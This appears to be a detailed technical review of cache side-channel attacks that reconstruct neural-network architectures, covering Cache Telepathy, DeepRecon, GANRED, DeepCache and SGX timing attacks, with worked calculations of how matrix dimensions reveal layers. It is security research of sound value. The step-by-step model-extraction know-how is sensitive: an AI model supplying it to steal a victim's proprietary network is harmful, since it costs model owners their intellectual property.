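Loop 3 needs four iterations, because 1,700 / 512 is about 3.3. The first two handle 512 rows each and leave 676, which OpenBLAS splits into two blocks of 338. The attacker sees three itcopy–kernel pairs after the oncopy calls and adds 1 to get four. The fourth iteration should take about 338 / 512 = 0.66 times as long as the second, which is full-sized. The formula gives 2 × 512 + 2 × 0.66 × 512, or about 1,700.

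When k is 1,152, Loop 2 runs five iterations. The first three cover 256 steps of k each, and the last two cover 192 each. The attacker counts five patterns and finds that the last takes 0.75 times as long as one that covers 256 steps, so k = 3 × 256 + 2 × 0.75 × 256 = 1,152.

The library packs the n columns 24 at a time, so it calls oncopy 11 times, and the last call packs only 16 columns. The attacker calculates n as 11 × 24 = 264, which is 8 more than the true value of 256.

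| Dimension | True value | Count from the trace | Ratio of durations | Calculated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m | 1,700 | 4 iterations of Loop 3 | 0.66 | about 1,700 |
| k | 1,152 | 5 patterns | 0.75 | 1,152 |
| n | 256 | 11 calls to oncopy | not needed | 264 |

The exact results for m and k depend on perfect timing, which a real attacker won't have. Still, a 5% error in the ratio for m would change the result by only about 34 rows, or 2%, because the attacker measures the full-sized blocks by counting alone. The estimate of n is rounded up to a multiple of 24, so it can be at most 23 columns too high if the count is right. Yan and colleagues ignore this error because 24 is small.

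### Removing noise

Miscounting calls can cause larger errors than imprecise timing. In the example, missing one oncopy call in every pattern would lower the estimate of n by only 24, but missing one itcopy call would lower the estimate of m from 1,700 to 1,188. The attacker therefore needs to separate real calls from noise before counting them.

Flush+Reload data needs little cleaning, but Prime+Probe produces short runs of false misses, which Yan and colleagues filtered out by their length and spacing. Spacing helps because oncopy calls come at nearly equal intervals, while noise is unlikely to. The intervals are similar because each call, except perhaps the last, packs the same number of columns, and the kernel then does the same amount of work on them. The repeated patterns should also help to expose errors, since all five in the example ought to contain 11 oncopy calls and four itcopy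 calls.

The 2018 preprint described Prime+Probe's noise as trivial to recognise and the two attacks as equally accurate. In the final 2020 paper, Yan and colleagues reported much more noise with Prime+Probe and some differences in the sizes it recovered, especially in the later parts of ResNet-50. On OpenBLAS, though, the filters worked well enough that both attacks left equally few candidate architectures.

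Yan and colleagues also ran each network on a single thread and kept it on one core, which made the victim easy to follow. Matrix libraries can split one multiplication across several cores. Calls from different threads would then overlap, probably making both the counting and the spacing filter less reliable.

### When the attacker gets only a range

The method can't determine m exactly if m is at most 2P, or k exactly if k is at most 2Q. On the test machine, 2P is 1,024 and 2Q is 512.

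If m = 900, OpenBLAS splits the matrix into two blocks of 450 rows, so the trace contains no full block of 512 rows to compare them with. The attacker knows from the two iterations that m is between 513 and 1,024, but can't narrow it down by comparing durations. If m is 512 or less, there is only one block and nothing to compare it with. The 2020 paper says the comparison fails because there is no smaller block, but the preprint says it fails because there is no full block, which fits the way OpenBLAS divides matrices.

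Yan and colleagues don't discuss a problem with matrices slightly above the limit. If m is between 1,025 and 1,536, Loop 3 has three iterations, and only the first handles a full block. The attacker can't use that iteration's duration, because it also includes packing B. Yan and colleagues' published trace has three iterations. They may have timed itcopy alone, which packs a full block of A even in the first iteration, or measured a full-sized iteration separately.

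This limit doesn't apply to n, because the 24-column units give a much finer count than the blocks of 16,384. The preprint used n as its example of a dimension that the attack couldn't determine exactly, but the final paper names only m and k. In its experiments on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, the error in n was always negligible.

Yan and colleagues report accurate values of m and k for all the VGG-16 layers they examined, for the first of ResNet-50's four types of module (a repeated group of layers), and for most layers in the fourth. In the second and third modules, they mostly got ranges. For one layer with m = 784, the range was 524 to 1,536, which is wider than two iterations would imply, perhaps to allow for a miscount.

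The claim about VGG-16 is hard to reconcile with the paper's stated limits. In a convolution, k is the number of input channels multiplied by the area of a filter. VGG-16's first layer has three input channels and 3-by-3 filters, so its k is 27. Under the paper's rule, the attacker should have been able to narrow this value only to a range.

The limits also change with the processor, so an attacker may learn different details about the same network on different machines. For Intel's Skylake server chips, later versions of OpenBLAS use P = 192 and Q = 384 for double-precision numbers. The attacker could measure m exactly from 385 upwards instead of 1,025, but would need k to be above 768.

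### Attacking Intel's MKL

Goto's algorithm is common enough that the attack applies well beyond one library. Teaching notes from the University of Texas at Austin say that current high-performance libraries all build on it, and OpenBLAS's *Developer manual* still says that the library's main multiplication code implements it. Some software computes convolutions by other methods, such as Fourier transforms or Winograd's algorithm, which reduces the number of multiplications. Yan and colleagues wrote in the preprint that similar cache attacks should work on these methods, but they did not test any.

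Yan and colleagues tested MKL, Intel's closed-source mathematics library. An attacker can't look up MKL's functions and block sizes in its source code, but can run their own copy and study it. Yan and colleagues traced the compiled program and found that it calls two packing functions and a kernel in the same pattern as OpenBLAS. For the preprint, they also recovered the pattern by monitoring the functions through the cache, and both methods gave the same result.

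To find the block sizes, they gradually increased one dimension of the input and noted when the number of iterations rose. If the count rose when m passed 400 and again when it passed 800, for example, the block would have 400 rows. They repeated this for each dimension, and according to the preprint, the results matched the sizes they found by examining the program by hand. After this preparation, the attacker can use the same four steps as for OpenBLAS.

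For small matrices, MKL skips the packing and has the kernel read the original matrices directly, because a small multiplication reuses the packed numbers too little to make up for the time packing takes. It also replaces the three nested loops with a single loop that divides only the largest of m, n and k into blocks.

The attacker can still count the iterations of this loop to find the largest dimension. The duration of each iteration gives the product of the other two dimensions, but not their separate values. If the product is 36,864, for example, the dimensions could be 64 and 576, or 128 and 288.

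Yan and colleagues could do this with Flush+Reload, but Prime+Probe gave them no useful information. They don't explain exactly why. The likely reason is that, without packing, the trace lacks the clusters from the copying functions and the nested pattern that those calls form. This leaves their noise filters with much less information for separating the victim's activity from false misses.

This mattered most for ResNet-50, whose first and fourth modules contain matrices small enough for MKL's special method. On MKL, Flush+Reload left 6,144 candidate architectures for the network's four modules, while Prime+Probe, which doesn't need shared memory, left 5.7 × 10<sup>15</sup>. Prime+Probe was therefore of little use against ResNet-50 on MKL, although it did as well as Flush+Reload on OpenBLAS.

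## How do matrix sizes lead back to the network's architecture?

The attacker counts and times calls inside the multiplication routine to get a value or a range for the dimensions m, k and n of each matrix multiplication. Yan and colleagues translate these dimensions into layers in the second half of *Cache Telepathy*. They can do this because frameworks arrange a layer's numbers into matrices in a standard way, so each dimension corresponds to part of the architecture, such as the number of filters.

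### A convolution as one multiplication

A fully connected layer is a matrix multiplication. The framework puts a batch of inputs into one matrix, with a row for each input. It multiplies this by a weight matrix with a row for each unit in the previous layer and a column for each unit in the new one. In a network made only of such layers, the number of multiplications equals the number of layers, and the sizes of the weight matrices give the number of units in each layer.

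A convolution takes some rearranging first. Suppose a layer has 64 filters, each 3 by 3, and its input is a 56-by-56 image with 64 channels. Each filter covers all the channels at once, so it contains 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 weights. The framework then does the following:

1. It writes out each filter as a row of 576 numbers, which gives a matrix of 64 rows and 576 columns.
2. It writes out each patch of the input that a filter will cover as a column of 576 numbers. There are 56 × 56 = 3,136 positions, so this matrix has 576 rows and 3,136 columns.
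3. It multiplies the two matrices. Each number in the result is the weighted sum for one filter at one position.
4. It folds each row of the result back into a 56-by-56 grid, which becomes one channel of the output.

In Yan and colleagues' results, n is the number of filters (64 here), k is the number of weights in each filter (576), and m is the number of positions (3,136). The order of the matrices above suggests that m, not n, would be the number of filters. The two are probably swapped because the framework stores matrices row by row while OpenBLAS reads them column by column, so the framework has to pass the matrices in the opposite order.

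When a batch contains several inputs, a convolutional layer does a separate matrix multiplication for each input, whereas a fully connected layer does one for the whole batch. The attacker can find the batch size by counting consecutive identical multiplications. VGG-16 has some identical adjacent layers, which could make the batch look larger, but its first two layers differ, so the attacker can take the batch size from those.

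### Reading a layer from m, k and n

The attacker applies these rules to each convolutional layer:

| Part of the architecture | How the attacker calculates it |
|---|---|
| Number of convolutional layers | number of multiplications / batch size |
| Number of filters | n |
| Filter width | √(k / n of the previous layer) |
| Padding | change in m from the previous layer, once the filter width is known |
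| Width of pooling or stride | √(m / m of the next layer) |

The rule for filter width works because k is the number of input channels times the filter's area, and the number of input channels is the number of filters in the previous layer. In the example above, k is 576 and the input has 64 channels. Dividing 576 by 64 gives 9, so the filters are 3 by 3. For the first layer, the attacker knows how many channels the network's input has, such as three for a colour image.

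The rule assumes square filters, because a 2-by-4 filter has the same area as a 1-by-8 one. Yan and colleagues note that filters in modern networks are nearly always square. InceptionV3, one of the networks in the DeepRecon experiments, is an exception because some of its filters are 1 by 7.

Padding is a border of zeros that a designer adds so that filters can reach the edges of the image. For a square input of width W, m is (W − R + P + 1)<sup>2</sup>, where R is the filter width and P is the total padding across the image. Yan and colleagues omit the 1, but without it even a 1-by-1 filter would shrink the image. If m stays the same across a layer with 3-by-3 filters, P must be 2, or one row or column of zeros on each side.

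A 2-by-2 pooling layer halves the width and height of its input, so m falls to a quarter. A convolution with a stride of 2 has the same effect. The attacker can't tell from the matrix sizes which one the network uses, so the 2018 preprint keeps both as candidates. The attacker also can't tell from the sizes whether a pooling layer takes the maximum or the average of each patch.

### Narrowing a range to one value

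When m or k is small compared with the library's blocks, the attacker measures only a range of possible values. The rules above still exclude most of that range, because filter widths and strides must be whole numbers.

Yan and colleagues demonstrate this on the third layer of ResNet-50's second module. They measured n for this layer and rounded it to 512 filters, but could only place k between 68 and 384. The previous layer's n came out as 118. If that layer feeds this one, k must be 118 multiplied by a square number:

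- for a 1-by-1 filter, k = 118 × 1 = 118
- for a 2-by-2 filter, k = 118 × 4 = 472
- for a 3-by-3 filter, k = 118 × 9 = 1,062

Only 118 lies in the range, so the filters are 1 by 1. In the published ResNet-50, the previous layer has 128 filters, so the measurement was 10 too low. The error doesn't change the result, because 128 also lies in the range and 128 × 4 = 512 does not.

The attacker isn't yet certain which layer feeds this one. Yan and colleagues got the same k when they assumed the module's first layer did. If it were the last layer of the previous module, k would be different. That layer has 256 filters in the published design, so k could be 256 but not 1,024. The filters are therefore 1 by 1 in all three cases.

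The stride between the first and second modules follows from a similar calculation. The attacker measured m as 3,072 for the last layer of the first module, and as somewhere between 524 and 1,536 for the first layer of the second. The ratio of the two must be a square number, and only 4 fits, since it gives an m of 768 for the second module. A ratio of 1 would give 3,072, which is too large, and a ratio of 9 would give about 341, which is too small. The pooling or stride therefore has a width of 2.

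The stride is correct, but both values of m are wrong. The images in these modules are 56 by 56 and 28 by 28 pixels, so the true values are 3,136 and 784. The first measurement and the deduced 768 are too low by the same percentage, about 2%, so the error cancels out in their ratio. Elsewhere in the paper, Yan and colleagues give the deduced value as 784 without explaining how they corrected it.

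### Shortcuts and activation functions

The same rules can show that two layers are not connected, even if one runs immediately after the other. ResNet-50's first module has four convolutions. In the published design, the first produces 256 channels, while the second takes 64 as input. The second layer's k is therefore smaller than the first layer's n, which would be impossible if the first fed the second.

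To find where a shortcut ends, the attacker measures the time between consecutive matrix multiplications. In that gap, the framework finishes processing one layer's output, for example with batch normalisation, and prepares the next layer's input. This time depends on the sizes of the two matrices, which the attacker already knows. Merging a shortcut takes extra time, so a gap that is unusually long for those sizes suggests that a shortcut ends there.

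In the first module, Yan and colleagues found such a gap after the fourth layer. A merge can only add outputs of the same size, so the shortcut had to start at a layer whose output matched the fourth layer's in both m and n, and only the first layer's did. They correctly concluded that the first layer lies on a separate path, parallel to the other three, and that the two paths meet after the fourth layer.

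The method failed in the third and fourth modules. The matrices there are small, so the framework does little work between multiplications and the extra time for a merge doesn't stand out. The attacker therefore has to keep several possible ways of connecting those layers as candidates.

*DeepCache* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) also describes connections as hard to recover, because doing so requires tracking how data moves between layers, which an attacker usually can't do remotely. After recovering the layers of a compiled network, the attack uses matching input and output sizes to decide which layers could be connected. This reduced the possible ways of connecting the layers from 10<sup>7</sup> to fewer than 100, though it may not leave just one.

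Matrix dimensions don't reveal activation functions, because these functions act on each value separately. Yan and colleagues propose monitoring libm, the standard C math library. Sigmoid and tanh need exponentials and usually call libm to compute them, while relu only compares a value with zero and doesn't need the library. Monitoring libm would therefore distinguish relu from the other two, but not sigmoid from tanh. They don't seem to have tested this, as the attacker in their experiments monitored only the two copying functions in the multiplication routine.

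### How many architectures remained

Yan and colleagues tested the attack on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, built with Keras, a programming interface for neural networks, and run by an older framework called Theano. They first calculated how many architectures an attacker would have to consider without the attack. They allowed 32 numbers of filters (the multiples of 64 up to 2,048) and filter widths from 1 to 11, which gives 32 × 11 = 352 options for each convolutional layer.

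Yan and colleagues counted only layers that differ from one another. VGG-16 has five kinds of convolutional layer, so it has 352<sup>5</sup> possibilities, or about 5.4 × 10<sup>12</sup>. ResNet-50 has four kinds of module with up to four layers each. Yan and colleagues put the number of ways to connect L layers within a module at L × 2<sup>L−1</sup>, which is 32 for four layers. One module then has 352<sup>4</sup> × 32 possibilities, about 4.9 × 10<sup>11</sup>, and four modules together have about 5.8 × 10<sup>46</sup>. The preprint gives this figure, and the final paper rounds it up to "more than 6 × 10<sup>46</sup>".

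To count what remains after the attack, they take each possible way of connecting the layers, multiply together the number of options left for each layer, and add up the results:

| Attack | Library | VGG-16 candidates | ResNet-50 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 6 × 10<sup>46</sup> |
| Flush+Reload | OpenBLAS | 16 | 512 |
| Flush+Reload | MKL | 64 | 6,144 |
| Prime+Probe | OpenBLAS | 16 | 512 |
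| Prime+Probe | MKL | 1,936 | 5.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> |

Yan and colleagues don't say how the 16 candidates for VGG-16 differ. One likely explanation is that m falls at four points between the five kinds of layer, and either pooling or a stride could cause each drop, which gives 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 combinations. If so, the attacker recovered the number and width of the filters in all five layers, and only the pooling was uncertain.

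One module accounts for nearly all of the largest number in the table. With Prime+Probe on MKL, ResNet-50's first three modules had only 41,472 possibilities combined. The fourth must therefore have had about 1.4 × 10<sup>11</sup>, down from 4.9 × 10<sup>11</sup> before the attack, so the attacker learned very little about it.

### What these numbers assume

The starting totals assume that the attacker knows how many layers the network has and the type of each. Yan and colleagues call this assumption conservative, because an attacker without that knowledge would face even more possibilities. That is true of the starting totals, but the remaining candidates also leave out some things the attacker may not know, including the activation functions.

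The assumption that the number of filters is a multiple of 64 matters more. It holds for VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and it lets the attacker correct measurement errors by rounding, for example from 118 to 128. But it is false for many networks. The ProxylessNAS-CPU network that Hong and colleagues reconstructed has a layer with 144 channels, which the attacker would round to 128.

Without this assumption, even a perfect count of the calls leaves 24 possible numbers of filters per layer, because OpenBLAS packs columns in groups of 24. Five layers then have 24<sup>5</sup> (about 8 million) possible combinations. The measured k of each following layer would exclude many of them, but the attacker could easily be left with more than 16 candidates.

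The preprint counted all 13 convolutional and three fully connected layers of VGG-16 and gave a starting total of 4 × 10<sup>35</sup>, although with six options for each fully connected layer, 352<sup>13</sup> × 6<sup>3</sup> is about 2.8 × 10<sup>35</sup>. The final paper counts only distinct layers, which makes its total more than 10<sup>22</sup> times smaller. The attack leaves 16 candidates in both versions, so the number of remaining candidates is a better measure of the attack than the size of the reduction.

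The final paper also leaves VGG-16's fully connected layers out of its count. The rules for matrices cover layers of this type, but neither version of the paper shows measured sizes for them.

### The cost of testing the candidates

An attacker who wants to copy the victim's network still has to find the right candidate by training them and comparing their answers with the victim's. Yan and colleagues estimate the cost by assuming that each candidate takes two days to train on a GPU rented at about $3 an hour, or $144 per network:

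| Victim and attack | Candidates | GPU days | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 on OpenBLAS, Flush+Reload | 16 | 32 | about $2,000 |
| ResNet-50 on OpenBLAS, Flush+Reload | 512 | 1,024 | about $74,000 |
| ResNet-50 on MKL, Flush+Reload | 6,144 | 12,288 | about $884,000 |

These figures are for training every candidate. An attacker could stop as soon as one agreed closely enough with the victim, and if they tried the candidates in random order, they would train about half of them on average. But Yan and colleagues didn't train the candidates, so they haven't shown that this step would identify the right one. Two candidates that differ only in whether they use pooling or a stride might agree with the victim about equally well.

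An attacker who only wants a good design would do better to search for a new architecture. Training 512 candidates would take about 24,600 GPU hours, more than 100 times the 200 that Cai and colleagues needed for such a search. The attack makes more sense for someone who needs this particular victim's architecture, for example to prepare a membership inference attack.

### The disagreement with DeepRecon

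At about the same time as Cache Telepathy, Hong and colleagues developed DeepRecon, which records the framework functions that a network calls. Each team pointed out what the other's attack couldn't recover.

Cache Telepathy recovers more than Hong and colleagues' account suggests. They argued that matrix multiplications reveal only the number of parameters in convolutional and fully connected layers, because pooling and activation layers are hard to describe as multiplications. But an attacker who measures n and k separately can often distinguish layers with the same total number of weights. For example, a layer with 64 filters of 576 weights and a layer with 192 filters of 192 weights both have 36,864 weights.

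Cache Telepathy detects that the image has shrunk and by how much, but not whether pooling or a stride was responsible. DeepRecon can distinguish the two directly because it monitors the separate functions for max-pooling and average-pooling. If the explanation above for VGG-16's 16 candidates is correct, the pooling calls alone would reduce them to one.

Hong and colleagues were right about activation functions. Cache Telepathy can detect these only by monitoring a different library, which amounts to watching function calls, as DeepRecon does. Hong and colleagues also noted that the multiplications have to run on the CPU. If a GPU does them, the routine that Cache Telepathy monitors doesn't run.

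Yan and colleagues replied in their final paper that DeepRecon is "less powerful" because it gives only the number and types of layers, not the number of units or the size of the filters. This fairly describes DeepRecon's results. Hong and colleagues wrote that they could also find the number of parameters by monitoring Eigen, the mathematics library TensorFlow uses, but the results they report are counts and sequences of function calls.

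DeepRecon, however, detects merges more reliably than Cache Telepathy. It records them directly, and its count for ResNet-50 was almost exact. Cache Telepathy has to infer them from gaps in time and couldn't do so in half of that network's modules. Layer sizes are probably more valuable than the sequence of functions if the victim has designed a new network, but the sequence is usually enough to recognise a published one.

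The two kinds of observation work better together. In their 2020 attack, Hong and colleagues monitored framework functions and also counted calls to oncopy, one of the copying functions that Cache Telepathy monitors. For one convolution in ProxylessNAS-CPU, they recorded 20 calls. They then looked for a match among about 60 combinations of input channels, filter width and stride in their lookup table, instead of calculating the dimensions from a formula.

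In the same paper, Hong and colleagues criticised Cache Telepathy for assuming that the attacker knows which family the victim's network belongs to. This criticism applies only to the candidate counts, which assume that the number of filters is a multiple of 64 and that layers repeat. The rules for turning matrices into layers don't depend on the family. Yan and colleagues tested the attack only on VGG and ResNet, which fit both assumptions.

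## Does the attack still work when no code is shared?

The attacks described so far depend on software that the attacker and the victim have in common. The Prime+Probe version of Cache Telepathy needs no shared memory, but the attacker still has to know which library the victim uses and study its code. Liu, Zuzak and colleagues overlook this version in *A Survey on Side-Channel-based Reverse Engineering Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2021) when they write that Cache Telepathy is impossible unless processes share the library.

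Two other attacks, GANRED and DeepCache, need neither shared memory nor known library functions. A GANRED attacker finds the architecture by trial and error, while a DeepCache attacker trains neural networks to recognise layers from their effect on the cache.

### GANRED

Yuntao Liu and Ankur Srivastava of the University of Maryland presented GANRED in 2020. The attacker builds their own network and adjusts it until it affects the cache the same way the victim's does. The attacker doesn't need to know which function caused which reading, because they only compare one trace with another.

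The survey by Liu, Zuzak and colleagues outlines the method, and Park, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *DNN Latency Sequencing*, describe how the attacker searches:

1. The attacker records the victim's cache activity with Prime+Probe during an inference.
2. For the first layer, they try every option on a list of possible layers, recording a trace of each.
3. They measure how far each trace is from the victim's and keep the option with the smallest difference.
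4. They add a second layer, try every option again, and continue in this way to the last layer.

The difference is the root-mean-square error. If v<sub>t</sub> is the victim's reading at time t, a<sub>t</sub> is the attacker's, and each trace has T readings, then

error = √( Σ (v<sub>t</sub> − a<sub>t</sub>)<sup>2</sup> / T )

The error is zero if the traces are identical.

The attacker can work on one layer at a time because a network runs its layers in order. The start of the trace depends on the first layer, so the attacker can settle that layer before moving to the next. Suppose each layer has 352 options, the number Yan and colleagues allowed in *Cache Telepathy*. Testing the 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16 one at a time would then take 352 × 13 = 4,576 tests, whereas testing every combination would take 352<sup>13</sup>, or about 1.3 × 10<sup>33</sup>. A news item from the University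 of Maryland, *Work by Srivastava, Liu wins Best Paper Award* (2020), describes the growth as linear in the number of layers. The total running time may grow somewhat faster, because testing each new candidate requires running all the earlier layers again.

Each test should also take little compute. Weights hardly affect the trace, so the attacker can run a candidate with random weights instead of training it, whereas a Cache Telepathy attacker has to train the remaining candidates.

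The name GANRED refers to generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator network that produces artificial examples is trained against a discriminator network that learns to tell them from real ones. In GANRED, the attacker's candidate network takes the role of the generator, the victim's trace is the real example, and the root-mean-square error replaces the discriminator. The error is a fixed formula and is not trained, so GANRED is a step-by-step search, and Park and colleagues' statement that it uses a GAN is misleading.

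Liu and Srivastava recovered the exact structure of four networks: AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, and VGG-11, VGG-16 and VGG-19. According to the University of Maryland, existing attacks only narrowed the search. But Hong and colleagues also reported exact reconstructions in the same year, using shared memory.

All four of GANRED's victim networks are simple chains of layers. Shortcut connections would probably be harder to recover, because an addition could take its second input from any of several earlier layers, and the resulting traces might look much the same.

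Park and colleagues point out two other limits. The attacker can only find layers that are on the list, so an unusual filter size would defeat the attack. GANRED also needs the last-level cache to hold a copy of everything in the cores' private caches, which it no longer does on modern Intel Xeon server processors.

The attacker presumably also has to run the candidates with the same library and type of processor as the victim. Otherwise, even the correct architecture would leave a different trace. The University of Maryland says that GANRED works without "code access", but this probably means only that the attacker doesn't have to read the library's code, though they would still need a copy to run.

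### What changes when a developer compiles the network

GANRED assumes that a given layer leaves much the same trace in the attacker's network as in the victim's. This assumption is reasonable when both run on a framework that uses the same library routines for every network, but less so when the developer has compiled the network.

Deep-learning compilers such as TVM and Glow turn a trained network into a DNN executable, a standalone program that needs no framework or mathematics library. Amazon has used TVM to speed up its machine-learning services, and PyTorch has included some compilation techniques since version 2.0. Developers use these compilers mainly for CPUs and other low-power hardware, because GPU makers already supply well-optimised libraries.

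In *DeepCache*, Liu and colleagues explain why earlier attacks don't carry over to these executables:

- **Memory:** The compiler puts the arithmetic code into the executable itself. Other programs have no identical pages for the system to merge, so Flush+Reload has nothing to monitor.
- **Functions:** The compiler generates new code for each network. The attacker can't look up the copying functions in advance, as they can with OpenBLAS.
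- **Optimisation:** The compiler adapts a layer's code to the network around it, for example by fusing a convolution with the relu that follows. The same convolution can therefore leave different traces in different networks.

They object to GANRED because optimisation may change the code for earlier layers when the attacker adds a layer to a candidate and recompiles it. The part of the trace that already matched may then stop matching. This is plausible, but they do not report running GANRED on an executable.

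DeepCache uses Prime+Probe and is designed to work without shared libraries. In their 2026 survey, Mohammadi and colleagues misleadingly group it with Cache Telepathy as an attack that uses Flush+Reload and probes shared libraries.

### Why compiled layers are still recognisable

The compiler divides each layer's work into blocks to make good use of the cache, much as OpenBLAS does. It chooses the blocks to suit each layer, so an attacker who recognises the blocks can often identify the layer.

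Liu and colleagues give the example of a convolution with 128 input channels, 256 filters of size 3 × 3, and an output of 14 × 14. The compiled program splits the 256 filters into eight groups of 32 and each row of 14 output positions into two halves of seven. It computes one block of 32 × 7 values at a time, so the layer takes 8 × 14 × 2 = 224 blocks.

The compiler also rearranges the weights in memory, because the processor can multiply several numbers with one instruction if they are next to each other. This arrangement, called the weight layout, affects which cache sets the program uses.

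The cache activity repeats as the program works through the blocks. The pattern depends on the work inside each block, and the number of repetitions depends on the number of blocks. Liu and colleagues call the pattern LoopI and the number of repetitions LoopO, after the program's inner and outer loops. Together they form the layer's fingerprint. They depend on the architecture and not on the weights, because the compiler doesn't use the weights to choose the blocks.

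### How DeepCache identifies a layer

The patterns are hard to see in a real trace. One round of Prime+Probe can take thousands of cycles, and in that time the victim's later activity hides much of what it did earlier. Liu and colleagues therefore use machine learning to extract the fingerprint:

1. Record the trace. Each round of Prime+Probe gives a row of ones and zeros, showing a hit or a miss for each monitored cache set. Many rounds produce a grid that a neural network can process like a black-and-white image.
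2. Describe the pattern. A network converts a piece of the trace into a list of numbers, for example 128 of them, which represents LoopI.
3. Count the repetitions. Another network finds the boundaries between repetitions, which gives LoopO.
4. Look up the result. The attacker compares both features with a database of known layers and takes the closest match.

To prepare, the attacker compiles known networks with the victim's compiler and records their traces in a database. Each entry lists a layer's type, sizes and weight layout. The types distinguish convolutions with a ReLU from those without, and maximum pooling from average pooling, which the matrix sizes in Cache Telepathy do not.

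The network in step 2 learns by contrastive learning, which trains it to give similar outputs for two traces of the same layer and different outputs for traces of different layers. It is an adapted ResNet. In each round of training, it receives two traces, x<sub>i</sub> and x′<sub>i</sub>, from each of n layers. If F(x) is its output for trace x, the estimated probability that layer i produced trace x<sub>j</sub> is

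P(i | x<sub>j</sub>) = exp(F(x<sub>i</sub>) · F(x<sub>j</sub>)) / Σ<sub>k</sub> exp(F(x<sub>k</sub>) · F(x<sub>j</sub>))

The dot product in the numerator is larger when the two outputs are more alike. Training raises P(i | x′<sub>i</sub>), where both traces come from layer i, and lowers P(i | x<sub>j</sub>) for traces from other layers. Two traces of the same layer differ mainly in their noise, so the network learns to ignore the noise and keep the pattern they share.

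Step 3 uses anomaly detection to find the boundaries between repetitions. Within one repetition, the program usually moves steadily through memory, so each row of the trace resembles the previous row shifted slightly. This pattern breaks at a boundary. Liu and colleagues train an encoder to compress the trace and a decoder to reconstruct it. Because boundaries are rare, the trained pair reconstructs them badly and the rest of the trace well. A large reconstruction error therefore marks a boundary.

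The encoder's input is a table that should show how often the victim used each cache set and how often it used each pair of sets together. For pairs, however, the formula in the paper only averages the two sets' separate frequencies, so two sets that are each active half the time score 0.5 whether they are always active together or never. The formula may be a misprint.

A more practical gap is that Liu and colleagues don't describe how the attacker would divide the trace of a whole inference into layers. The procedure works on the trace of one layer at a time, so an attack on an unknown network would have to start with this division.

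### How accurate DeepCache was

The tests used an Intel Core i7-9700K, a desktop processor with a 32 KB level-1 data cache for each core and a 12 MB last-level cache. The attacker must run on the same core as the victim for the level-1 attack, but can run on any core for the last-level attack. Monitoring the whole last-level cache would have been too slow, so Liu and colleagues monitored 64 neighbouring sets chosen at random.

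They collected 372 layers from 30 published image-recognition networks and kept the two victims, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, out of the training data. The table gives the share of layer types, sizes and weight layouts that they recovered correctly:

| Compiler and victim | Level-1 attack: types / sizes / layouts | Last-level attack: types / sizes / layouts |
|---|---|---|
| TVM, ResNet-18 | 95.2% / 96.2% / 100% | 95.2% / 92.6% / 91.9% |
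| TVM, VGG-16 | 88.2% / 89.5% / 100% | 100% / 100% / 100% |
| Glow, ResNet-18 | 94.4% / 71.9% / 71.0% | 100% / 100% / 100% |
| Glow, VGG-16 | 81.3% / 87.5% / 100% | 100% / 100% / 100% |

Liu and colleagues summarise these results as an accuracy above 80% in many complex cases. All the last-level cache results are above 90%, and only two of the twelve level-1 results are below 80%. However, the attacked networks have only 21 and 23 layers, so one mistake changes the score for layer types by at least four percentage points.

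The last-level attack did better even though that cache takes longer to probe and gives a less detailed record over time. Liu and colleagues traced most of the level-1 errors to code that Glow had optimised poorly. In one convolution, a loop ran 512 times and read two new cache lines each time, enough to fill the 512-line level-1 cache twice. By the time the attacker probed the cache, the victim had used nearly every set, so the trace showed no pattern. The pattern remained visible in the last-level cache, which is too large for this loop to fill.

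They also say that the last-level attack did better than the level-1 attack on networks compiled with TVM. This was true for VGG-16, but for ResNet-18 the last-level attack recovered sizes and weight layouts less accurately.

The perfect scores probably overstate how well the attack would work on a new design, because a lookup can only return layers that are in the database. VGG-16 has a fully connected layer with 25,088 inputs and 4,096 outputs, an unusual size outside the VGG family. To identify it, the attacker must have had an entry for the same layer, perhaps from a similar network such as VGG-19. An original network might have several layers with no match in the database.

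An attacker can correct some mistakes by hand. Wrong matches often have low similarity scores, which shows where to look. The attacker then searches the next-best matches for one whose input and output sizes fit the neighbouring layers. Liu and colleagues found that this would fix 8 of 11 errors in the level-1 results.

### Connecting the layers

DeepCache identifies layers but not the connections between them. Liu and colleagues use Yan and colleagues' formula to count the ways the layers could be connected, which gives about 2.2 × 10<sup>7</sup> possible graphs for VGG-16 and 9.6 × 10<sup>7</sup> for ResNet-18.

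Some connections can be ruled out because the layers' sizes don't match, for example when one layer outputs 128 channels of 28 by 28 and the other takes 64 channels of 56 by 56. Ruling these out left 16 possible graphs for VGG-16 and 80 for ResNet-18. VGG-16 is a simple chain, but several of its neighbouring layers have outputs of the same size, so comparing sizes presumably can't exclude shortcuts between them.

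### What the attacker gives up

The attacks replace knowledge of the library's code with other kinds of preparation:

| | Cache Telepathy, with Prime+Probe | GANRED | DeepCache |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | The library's functions and block sizes | A list of possible layers and a way to run them as the victim does | The victim's compiler and a database of compiled layers |
| How they find a layer | Calculate its sizes from counts and durations | Try every option on the list | Look up the closest known layer |
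| What they recover | Sizes or ranges, and several candidate architectures | One architecture | The most similar layers, and several possible graphs |
| Networks attacked | VGG-16, ResNet-50 | AlexNet, VGG-11, VGG-16, VGG-19 | VGG-16, ResNet-18 |

A Cache Telepathy attacker can calculate a size they had never considered, at least when the matrices are large enough, while a GANRED or DeepCache attacker can only choose from options they prepared. Attacking without a shared library is therefore possible on more systems, but it is less suitable for stealing unusual designs, which are the most valuable targets.

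DeepCache's results also weaken the argument that GANRED can't work on executables because the same layer may compile to very different code in different networks. DeepCache identifies the victim's layers by comparing them with layers from other networks, which works only if the compiled code is often similar. GANRED might therefore work on some executables, at least when adding a layer doesn't change the code for the earlier ones.

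### Later attacks on CPUs

Park and colleagues recovered architectures where shared memory is forbidden, but they timed instructions instead of the cache. The networks they attacked ran in SGX enclaves, areas of memory that Intel processors protect even from the operating system. The attacker controls the operating system, as a dishonest cloud provider could, for example, and therefore has far more power than an ordinary program sharing the processor.

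The attacker uses this control to interrupt the enclave after almost every instruction and measure how long the instruction took. The attacker can learn little from one duration, because many instructions take about the same time, but can identify the running function from a long series. Park and colleagues first work out the sequence of functions, then the path the program took inside each one, and finally the architecture that would produce this behaviour. They average measurements from several inferences to reduce noise.

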